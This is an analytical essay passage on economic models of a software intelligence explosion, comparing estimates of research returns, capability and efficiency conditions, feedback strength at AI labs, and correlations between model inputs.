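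Naam concludes more broadly that the gains from adding agents look logarithmic at best. Each tenfold increase in agents would then add the same amount to the pace of research, whereas with a λ of 0.6 it would multiply the pace by about four. Logarithmic gains couldn't sustain an explosion if ideas keep getting harder to find at a constant rate. But his evidence is mostly about whether larger groups solve harder problems. He accepts that they can solve many problems faster, and the pace of research may depend on both.

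OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. As Naam points out, the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed, so this success doesn't settle whether adding researchers always speeds up research.

Laboratories have better data, but may not publish it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with no strong diminishing returns so far. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. A twofold speed-up is also a weak test of a limit that might appear only at a fivefold or tenfold speed-up.

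### Faster researchers and more researchers

Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, which predates his model with Houlden, also reduces the value of extra research effort with an exponent, called the parallelisation penalty. The default is 0.7, so doubling research effort counts as a 62% increase. One reviewer argued for a much harsher penalty and tried 0.1, which makes a doubling count as only a 7% increase. Under the model's best-guess settings, this change delayed the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

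A reader of the review objected that the model applies the penalty even when no researchers are added. Suppose AI takes over coding, which had filled half of every research cycle, so the same researchers now finish each cycle in half the time. The pace of research should double, because without new people there is no extra duplication. The model penalizes this speedup as if the project had hired more people.

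The objection is sound and matters a lot. If N is the number of researchers and v is how fast each one works, the pace of research should be proportional to v · N^λ, not to (v · N)^λ. With 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast, λ at 0.6 and labour as the only input, the first formula gives a 231-fold speed-up and the second gives a 59-fold one.

Davidson and Houlden's later model separates thinking speed from the number of copies when calculating the initial speed-up, with exponents of 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for copies. After that, it treats every software improvement as adding parallel copies. If laboratories could instead use all those improvements to make their AI researchers think faster, labour-only returns would start at 0.5/0.25, or 2.0, rather than 1.2. The model may therefore understate how strongly research accelerates.

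However, faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. If a research cycle is ten days of thinking and ten days of waiting for results, thinking 30 times as fast shortens it from 20 days to about 10.3. Even instant thinking would only double the pace. Making researchers faster instead of adding more avoids duplicated work and most coordination problems, but the sequential experiments that Trammell describes still limit progress.

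Chan and colleagues suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, counting a more capable AI as some number of extra copies of a less capable one undervalues it. Trammell also expects AI researchers to improve much faster than people can at judging which experiments to run.

He warns, however, that copies of today's models have very similar biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If AI researchers repeat one another's mistakes more often than people do, λ could be lower for them than for the human researchers on whom the estimates are based. Trammell thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, which would raise λ.

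## What happens when AI's contribution to research changes over time?

Growth models that begin with full automation assume that AI does all the research, so they fix the strength of the feedback from the start. In a real laboratory, AI and people share the work, and the division changes with every new AI model. This also changes how much software improvements speed up research.

### Capability and efficiency

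Tadepalli builds this shift into the Jones equation by dividing AI research into tasks. In the usual version of the equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so his model separates two kinds of progress:

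- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

In Tadepalli's model, people can do every task, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. Tadepalli treats the tasks as complements and sets their elasticity of substitution, σ, to 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model.

Research output then has two limits. It can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, and it can't exceed

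human labour ÷ (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

where the human-only share is the fraction of tasks that AI can't do. The table applies his formula to a few cases and gives research output relative to people working alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
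| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, people are the bottleneck, and a hundredfold increase in AI labour adds about a third. Raising AI's share of tasks from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing when AI labour is only ten times human labour, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

### The two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli assumes that efficiency rises as A^η and that the human-only share falls as A^(−κ), where A is the software level. (He writes μ for κ.) A software intelligence explosion requires both of these:

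efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λκ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. Human-only tasks limit research output, and capability returns are the number of times that limit doubles when cumulative research doubles. The smaller of the two returns determines the long-run outcome, with the same threshold of 1 as for labour-only returns.

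If AI's efficiency improves fast enough but its capability does not, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress. In the opposite case, AI takes on more and more tasks but adds too little labour to do them, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

In this model, an explosion is possible even though the human-only share never reaches zero. In their 2019 chapter on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones had emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Tadepalli instead emphasises how quickly the remaining human tasks disappear, which researchers can already try to measure.

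Tadepalli departs from everyday usage by counting any improvement at a task AI can already do as efficiency, even if the AI surpasses the best people at choosing research directions. His definitions therefore assume that, within a single task, many poor attempts can add up to one excellent one. He concedes that his objection about the students applies here too, but considers the assumption more acceptable for one task than for research as a whole.

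### The estimates

Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. In continuously compounded annual rates, that is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that would give very different results if used separately.

| What improved | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
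| Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training efficiency, counting only gains that don't depend on the size of the run | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Leaving out the last estimate would raise efficiency returns to 1.26. The result also depends on the denominator, for which Tadepalli uses staff growth at the leading laboratories. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that rate instead would put efficiency returns at 4.4. Counting experimental compute as an input would lower them to 0.80.

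Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizons in three steps:

1. He ranks tasks by how long a human expert needs, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
2. He assumes that working time follows a Pareto distribution above four hours. The share of working time in tasks longer than T then falls as T^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.
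3. He multiplies k by the growth of the time horizon, 1.93 a year, and by 0.46, the share of that growth due to software.

Dividing the result by (1−σ) and by staff growth gives

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. To allow for uncertainty, he then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
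| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability returns is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their baseline values than above them.

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. In 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. The reverse happens in 7%, and both fall short in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the distributions to span the published evidence.

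He considers the source of the uncertainty a more useful result. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in 0% of draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of draws in the fifth with the fastest. This is partly because the central value for efficiency returns is so close to 1 that a small change can reverse the outcome.

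### What if long tasks are harder to automate?

The value of k depends on very few long tasks. Tadepalli fits it to 96 METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. METR's suite contains 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but only five have measured times, so the fit leaves out the other 26. Leaving out long tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, which raises k.

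The estimate also depends on where the tail begins. It is 1.31 if the tail starts at four hours, 0.73 at two hours and 0.52 at one hour. Tadepalli uses 0.52 as the bottom of his range. The top, 1.87, comes from a study in which METR asked open-source developers to submit only jobs of up to about two hours.

The next table shows what different values of k imply if Tadepalli's other inputs stay the same. The last column is an approximate recalculation of his simulation with k fixed. A working month is 160 hours.

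| k | Remaining human work automated by each doubling of the horizon | Working time in tasks longer than a month | Capability returns | Draws with an explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.31 | 60% | 0.6% | 3.45 | 56% |
| 0.73 | 40% | 5% | 1.9 | 45% |
| 0.52 | 30% | 11% | 1.4 | 32% |
| 0.30 | 19% | 24% | 0.8 | 13% |

His baseline implies that researchers spend less than 1% of their time on tasks that take over a month. This share could be realistic if month-long projects are collections of short tasks that AI can do one by one. It is too low if the difficulty lies in keeping track of the whole project and revising the plan as results come in.

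In Tadepalli's simulation, k accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty, but he never draws a value below 0.52. With the other inputs at their baselines, capability returns fall below 1 once k drops to about 0.38. A heavier tail than any he considered could therefore make capability the bottleneck.

Task length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context, unlike much real research. Suppose 5% of research time goes to work that AI can't do, however long its time horizon becomes. The human-only share then stops falling at 5%, capability returns drop to zero, and there is no explosion in Tadepalli's model.

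Even so, research could speed up a great deal before the remaining 5% held it back. With σ at 0.61, the limit on research output is about 2,200 times what people could achieve alone. If λ is 0.6, that would make research about 100 times as fast at a given level of idea difficulty. If the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the limits are 20 times the output and about 6 times the speed. The capability condition therefore determines whether acceleration can continue forever, but it is little help in estimating how fast research could become in the meantime.

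### When would the acceleration begin?

Tadepalli's two conditions describe what eventually happens if η and κ stay constant at every software level, but neither parameter is likely to stay constant forever. If software has a ceiling, η must eventually reach zero, and the efficiency condition would fail once η fell about 7% below its baseline.

Even with constant parameters, the strength of the feedback changes over time. Suppose AI can do 95% of research tasks, but the chips supply only as much labour as the human staff. Research output is then the sum of human and AI labour, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises output by 0.5%. Current returns are half of 1.07, or about 0.53, and progress slows. It accelerates only when AI supplies more than about 14 times as much labour as people do.

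Now suppose a laboratory's AI can do only half the tasks but already supplies ten times as much labour as the staff. People are the bottleneck, so automating more of their tasks helps a lot. Current returns are about 2.4, and progress accelerates immediately. Both laboratories have the same η, κ and long-run outcome, but an observer who measured the feedback today would reach opposite conclusions about them.

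### When one sector helps another

All of this concerns software research alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, for example, better software could help engineers design better chips, which would speed up software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

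Linked sectors can accelerate even when neither could do so alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.9% and the speed of chip progress by 0.2%, and that the same holds with software and chips swapped. Alone, each sector's progress would slow down, because 0.9% is less than 1%. But when both sectors improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so both accelerate. For larger networks, the equivalent test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects exceeds 1.

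In this example, progress accelerates slowly at first. If both sectors initially take a year to double, each later doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. After nearly three years, progress is only 23% faster than at the start, although the equations reach infinity after about 15 years.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough, which is similar to Tadepalli's capability condition. The six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, so it is not a forecast from today's position.

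The economic loop is also slower than the software loop, because it involves raising money and building things. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main estimate partly for that reason, but they point out that it can operate within a single company before AI visibly affects the wider economy. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips that help train better models.

### Feedback that strengthens and then fades

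The strength of the feedback itself changes in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His central quantity is a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = (share of the gain passed on × gain) ÷ hardening

The gain is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity. The share passed on is the part that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the reproduction number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1. With constant values, the reproduction number equals labour-only returns, αλ/β.

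Burtsev sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of current methods at 1. As capability rises, laboratories pass on a larger share of each gain, starting at half and approaching all of it. Hardening also rises and becomes infinite at the limit. The reproduction number therefore rises at first, then falls.

He places AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. AGI here means broad competence at a specified set of tasks, and ASI means much better performance on the same tests. The times in the table come from his simulations, and the reproduction numbers follow from his formula.

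| Gain | Reproduction number at the start | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 3, the reproduction number is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, and never far above 1. That period ends well before AGI, yet AGI arrives in about half the time it would take without feedback. Whether the reproduction number is above 1 today would therefore be a poor guide to the overall speed of progress.

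Fast progress is not evidence that the reproduction number is above 1 either, because more chips or more researchers can speed up progress without changing that number. Conversely, feedback that has just crossed the threshold may be too weak to notice. Burtsev also includes a six-month delay before an improvement helps research, which limits how fast gains can compound, however much effort laboratories put in. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a small lead can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year.

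Laboratories can reinforce one another, as the two sectors did in the made-up example. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers each have a reproduction number below 1 but share improvements freely. They get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years with 20% less research effort than a group of secretive laboratories, which takes 6.1 years.

Burtsev has no estimates of the gain, the share passed on or the rate of hardening, so he chose values to illustrate different outcomes, not to forecast them. The 24 years to AGI without feedback come from expert surveys with medians around 2050. Those experts presumably already expected AI to help with research, so adding feedback may count some of that help twice.

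### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues attempt an estimate for the present. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In their model, progress accelerates on its own if

returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5. Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

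Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, or 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

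The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. They take the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but also list an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold a year, which would double the returns to research and cut the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. However, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, or about 2% to 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

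A separate calculation also suggests that the feedback is still too weak. Older data on the trade-off between training and running models imply that one point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the rise to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half, and possibly all. Laboratories don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think they still spend little on running AI researchers compared with staff and experiments.

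The average gain per point since early 2025 can hide a recent increase. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first eight points and to four times that level over the next eight, the gain per point rose from 5% to 13%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback is strengthening and cite several reported measures. They also point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

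| Measure | Source | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in productivity from AI | METR survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Gain in productivity from AI | Anthropic staff, 2026 | About 4-fold |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8-fold increase |
| How often AI makes better research decisions than people | Anthropic | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
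| Share of research compute spent on internal AI coding | OpenAI, six months to July 2026 | 100-fold increase |

All of these figures are self-reported, either by the companies or by workers judging their own productivity. Most also measure activity rather than progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without improving the next model eight times as fast. A 100-fold rise in computing for AI coding is an increase in an input, and if it brings only modest progress, that is evidence of lower returns.

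Stronger feedback may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI improves only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that part can never make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such periods of stronger feedback "growth spurts" and think they are likely.

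Anthropic's automation index comes closest to measuring capability in Tadepalli's sense. As Tadepalli describes it, the company divided its research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. According to Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

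As a rough check, we can assume that only people can do the other 74% of the work. In Tadepalli's model, research output would then be at most 2.2 times what people would achieve alone, however much AI labour was available. With λ at 0.6, research would be at most 1.6 times as fast, which is less than the roughly twofold speed-up that METR reportedly found at Anthropic. If both figures are right, some of the speed-up came from AI helping with work that people still led, or from other sources, such as more chips.

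The index also gives a much lower estimate of capability returns. Between February and August, the human-led share fell from about 99% to 74%, a continuously compounded rate of decline of about 0.6 a year. The time-horizon method implies a rate of 2.5. Replacing 2.5 with 0.6 and keeping Tadepalli's other inputs reduces capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

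There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Leading a piece of work is a higher standard than completing a task half the time, and staff may take months to hand over work that AI can already do. The Pareto tail also begins only at four hours, so Tadepalli's method doesn't predict how quickly AI takes over shorter tasks. Anthropic has published only totals. If it released the ratings and typical length of each category, researchers could estimate k from real AI research instead of 15 long test tasks.

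## Are the parameters independent of one another?

Each run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation needs four numbers, and the computer draws each one separately. A very large initial speed-up is therefore as likely to come with poor returns to research as with good ones. Whether that is reasonable depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word for three different properties:

- Researchers can estimate one parameter without knowing the other.
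- Learning one parameter's value gives no information about the other's. A simulation with separate draws assumes this.
- One parameter can change during a takeoff without changing the other.

Parameters can be independent in one sense but not in another. For example, growth data can't separate λ (duplication) from β (idea difficulty), even if the two are unrelated in reality.

### Why growth data give only a ratio

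When growth is steady, a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 fit the data exactly as well as 0.35 and 0.25, because both pairs have a ratio of 1.4. A sudden change in effort would distinguish the two pairs. If effort doubled overnight, software progress would speed up by 62% with the first pair and 27% with the second.

Real data rarely contain such a break. The table shows what Erdil and colleagues could estimate in three cases. Figures after ± are standard errors, and those in brackets are 90% ranges.

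| Case | λ | β | λ/β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US productivity | 1.33 ± 0.82 | 5.42 ± 2.51 | 0.25 ± 0.06 |
| Image recognition | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 0.99 (0.22–4.05) | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Computer chess | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.15 |

For US productivity and image recognition, the ratio is much better known than either parameter, though the US ratio assumes that λ is positive. Chess is the exception, because testing and efficiency didn't rise in step. But chess developers may have run more tests when progress looked promising, and Erdil and colleagues couldn't correct for this.

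The image-recognition row also shows why a forecaster shouldn't draw λ and β separately from their published ranges. Each range spans a factor of about 20, but the estimated ratio of the two varies only threefold. If they were independent, it would vary roughly 65-fold. The data leave each parameter very uncertain but constrain their ratio fairly well, so if λ is high, β must be high too.

β has a further complication, which is that its value depends on the unit. Tadepalli points out that the software level has no natural unit. If one measure of software doubles twice as often as another, as parallel copies do compared with training efficiency in Davidson and Houlden's estimates, β is half as large on the faster measure. Combining a λ from one study with a β from another is therefore safe only if both describe software in the same way.

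When AI labour is the only input, the speed of a takeoff depends on λ − β, which the ratio alone doesn't determine. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a difference of 0.39, at which research becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings of software. If the ratio stays the same but λ varies across its range for image recognition, the same speedup takes anywhere from 2 to 41 doublings. Research accelerates in all of these cases, and the growth data can't show which is right.

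### One cause behind three inputs

Three of Davidson and Houlden's four inputs depend on the labour weight, α, which isn't itself one of the four. These are labour-only returns (αλ/β), the response to extra parallel labour (αλ) and the initial speed-up.

The speed-up depends on α because research gains less from a large increase in AI labour if labour matters less. In the growth model, the speed-up equals 30^(αλ) × 30^α. The table shows what happens if α falls from a half to a third while λ stays at 0.6 and β at 0.25.

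| | α = 1/2 | α = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up | 15 | 6 |
| Labour-only returns | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Response to parallel labour | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Years of AI progress in the first year | 5.8 | 2.1 |

The last row applies the model's rules with the median ceiling. Lowering only the initial speed-up would give 3.7 years of progress, and lowering only the other two inputs would give 3.3. A run that draws each input separately can easily produce one of these mixed cases, but if α causes the change, all three inputs move together.

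Davidson and Houlden base their range for the speed-up mostly on surveys rather than on this formula, which weakens the link between the speed-up and α but doesn't remove it. They ask AI researchers what abundant labour could achieve on fixed hardware, and the answers depend on how much a shortage of computing power would hold research back, which is what α describes.

The distance to the ceiling is also linked to returns, which should be somewhat higher when the ceiling is farther away. Davidson and Houlden reduce their estimate of returns from 1.7 to allow for progress before full automation, by an amount that depends on the distance to the ceiling. If software improves by three orders of magnitude beforehand, as they assume, their rule gives returns of 1.13 at full automation when the remaining distance is six orders of magnitude and 1.43 when it is 16.

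### The case for separate draws

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden consider the objection that αλ and β are more fundamental than returns, so the simulation should draw those and calculate returns from them. They reply that their best evidence is about returns, not about β. If the evidence puts labour-only returns at 2, for example, β has to be 0.15 when a run draws 0.3 for αλ, and 0.3 when it draws 0.6. Drawing β separately would produce many runs that contradict the evidence.

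This is a good answer if the uncertainty is about λ. Growth data constrain the ratio λ/β, so a higher λ comes with a higher β and leaves returns unchanged. The answer doesn't work for α, which isn't part of that ratio. If computing power and labour have grown equally fast, the estimate of λ/β is the same whatever α is, so a higher α raises both αλ and labour-only returns. If computing power has grown faster, as at OpenAI since late 2022, a lower α also reduces the estimate of λ/β, which strengthens the link between αλ and labour-only returns.

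How much this matters depends on how uncertain α is. In the simulation, αλ varies fourfold and labour-only returns vary ninefold. If α accounted for all of the variation in αλ, the correlation between the two inputs would be about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale. If α varied only twofold and λ accounted for the rest, the correlation would be under 0.2.

Davidson and Houlden accept that a more sophisticated approach is possible but doubt it would change their conclusions much, because they are far less sure of the parameters' values than of how to sample them. That is plausible for the middle of the forecast, but less so for the extremes.

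### Using up the easy improvements

Progress before full automation links the parameters in the opposite direction. Davidson and Houlden say that if the first AI to automate all research makes software progress 30 times as fast, somewhat weaker systems may already have made it 10 times as fast. Those systems would have found many of the easier improvements, so software would be closer to its ceiling and returns would be lower when full automation arrived. Davidson and Houlden's main simulation starts at full automation and leaves out this link, so they expect it to overestimate the size of the explosion.

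"Easy improvements running out" can mean two things, and one has better evidence than the other. In the Jones equation with constant parameters, earlier progress slows research but leaves returns unchanged. With β at 0.25, if AI assistance had made software 100 times better than it would otherwise have been, the same research effort would improve software about a third as fast, but labour-only returns would still be 1.2.

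Returns fall only under a further assumption, such as Davidson and Houlden's rule that they decline steadily on the way to the ceiling. Under that rule, one extra year's worth of AI progress before full automation brings the ceiling a year closer and lowers returns from 1.2 to 1.09. A little under two extra years' worth would lower returns below 1, and progress would then slow from the first day.

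The cause of a decline in returns also matters, because parameters that change together have different effects from parameters that change alone. Two laboratories with identical returns could therefore slow down at quite different rates. The simulation keeps αλ fixed, so returns fall only when β rises. Suppose returns fall from 1.2 to 0.6. If β has doubled, each doubling of software takes about 15% longer than the last. If α has halved instead, because AI labour has outgrown the supply of experiments, each doubling takes only about 7% longer.

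### The gradual-automation variant

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of the model that starts with present-day AI, which initially adds 10% to the pace of software progress. The boost then grows linearly for five years until it reaches the value drawn for that run, between 2 and 32. In the model, this growth comes from computing power, which doubles 12 times over the period, a roughly 4,000-fold increase.

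The variant raises two of the inputs because software starts further from its ceiling. The median for labour-only returns rises from 1.2 to 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1, and the median distance to the ceiling from 11 years of AI progress to 14, with a range of 9 to 19. Returns then fall as software improves, so a run with rapid early progress has lower returns later. In this respect, the variant models the loss of easy improvements.

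| Outcome | Gradual automation | Sudden full automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 59% | 56% |
| At least 10 years of progress within one year | 32% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within four months | 48% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress within four months | 24% | 12% |

The probability of extreme outcomes roughly doubles when the model includes depletion, even though losing easy improvements might be expected to make them rarer. Davidson and Houlden think this is probably because they also raised the two inputs. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of depletion, which would take two sets of runs with the same starting values, one with depletion and one without.

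The result may also arise because the variant applies, from the first day, the feedback rule that the main model uses after full automation. This rule treats AI labour as the whole research workforce, even though AI adds only 10% to the pace at the start. Even with that boost removed and the other inputs at their medians, software progress would become about ten times as fast within three and a half years. That speed-up seems too large for a period when people do most of the research. The variant is a useful attempt to include depletion, but its 32% isn't a better forecast than the main model's figure.

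### What correlation does to the extremes

A very fast takeoff generally needs several favourable inputs at once. In Davidson and Houlden's ranges, a quarter of runs have an initial speed-up above 16, and a quarter have labour-only returns above about 2.1. A run with those two values and the other inputs at their medians produces about ten years of AI progress in the first year. A quarter of runs have a speed-up below 4, and a quarter have returns below about 0.7. A run with those values produces only 1.2 years of progress.

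The correlations in the following example are made up for illustration. In the second row, half of the runs draw both inputs from the same quarter of their ranges (for instance, both from the top quarter), and the rest draw them independently. In the third row, half draw them from opposite quarters instead.

| How the inputs are linked | Both in the top quarter | Both in the bottom quarter | One in the top, one in the bottom |
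| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate draws | 6% | 6% | 13% |
| Positive correlation | 16% | 16% | 6% |
| Negative correlation | 3% | 3% | 31% |

Each input on its own has the same distribution in every row, but the two are five times as likely to both be high with the positive correlation as with the negative one. The same ratio holds for both being low.

The shared role of α produces a positive correlation, which makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs more likely than they are in the published simulation. Depletion produces a negative correlation, because the runs with the largest speed-ups then tend to have lower returns and less room to improve. Neither should have much effect on the chance of three years of progress in one year, which is close to the middle of the simulated results, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year is more sensitive to both.

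The evidence favours the positive link between the speed-up and returns. This link follows from the assumption that research needs both labour and computing power, and estimates of α differ. Davidson and Houlden use a half, while OpenAI's budget suggests about a third. The corresponding negative link requires returns to fall as software improves, and the historical data are too sparse to show whether they do.

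Depletion would also have to be large to cancel the effect of a higher α. Raising α from a third to a half raises returns by 50%. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, undoing that would take an extra 3.7 years' worth of AI progress before full automation. A higher α would also speed up research before full automation, so depletion would cancel some of the gain, but probably not all of it. Depletion could still matter a good deal for the most extreme outcomes, because it brings the ceiling closer in the runs that would otherwise go furthest.

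### Forecasts with linked inputs

Davidson and Houlden report no run with correlated inputs. Tadepalli's simulation wasn't designed to test correlation, and it draws six inputs separately. But it calculates both efficiency returns and capability returns by dividing by the growth of research staff, so drawing slow staff growth raises both returns in that run.

The link between the two returns has a small effect. If they were unrelated, both would exceed 1 in about 48% of draws, compared with the 49% that Tadepalli reports. Staff growth varies less than twofold in the simulation, so it can't move the two returns very far together.

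Tadepalli justifies the separate draws by saying that the inputs come from unrelated data sources. This suggests that the measurement errors are unrelated, but the quantities themselves may still be linked. For instance, better training methods could make AI cheaper to run and also let it do longer tasks, which would raise both returns.

Even a much stronger correlation would have a limited effect on this result. Efficiency returns fail to exceed 1 in 44% of draws and capability returns in 15%, so both must exceed 1 in at least 41% of draws. They can't both do so in more than 56%, the share in which efficiency returns exceed 1. Davidson and Houlden's chance of ten years of progress in one year isn't confined to such a narrow range, and depends on how often several inputs are high together.
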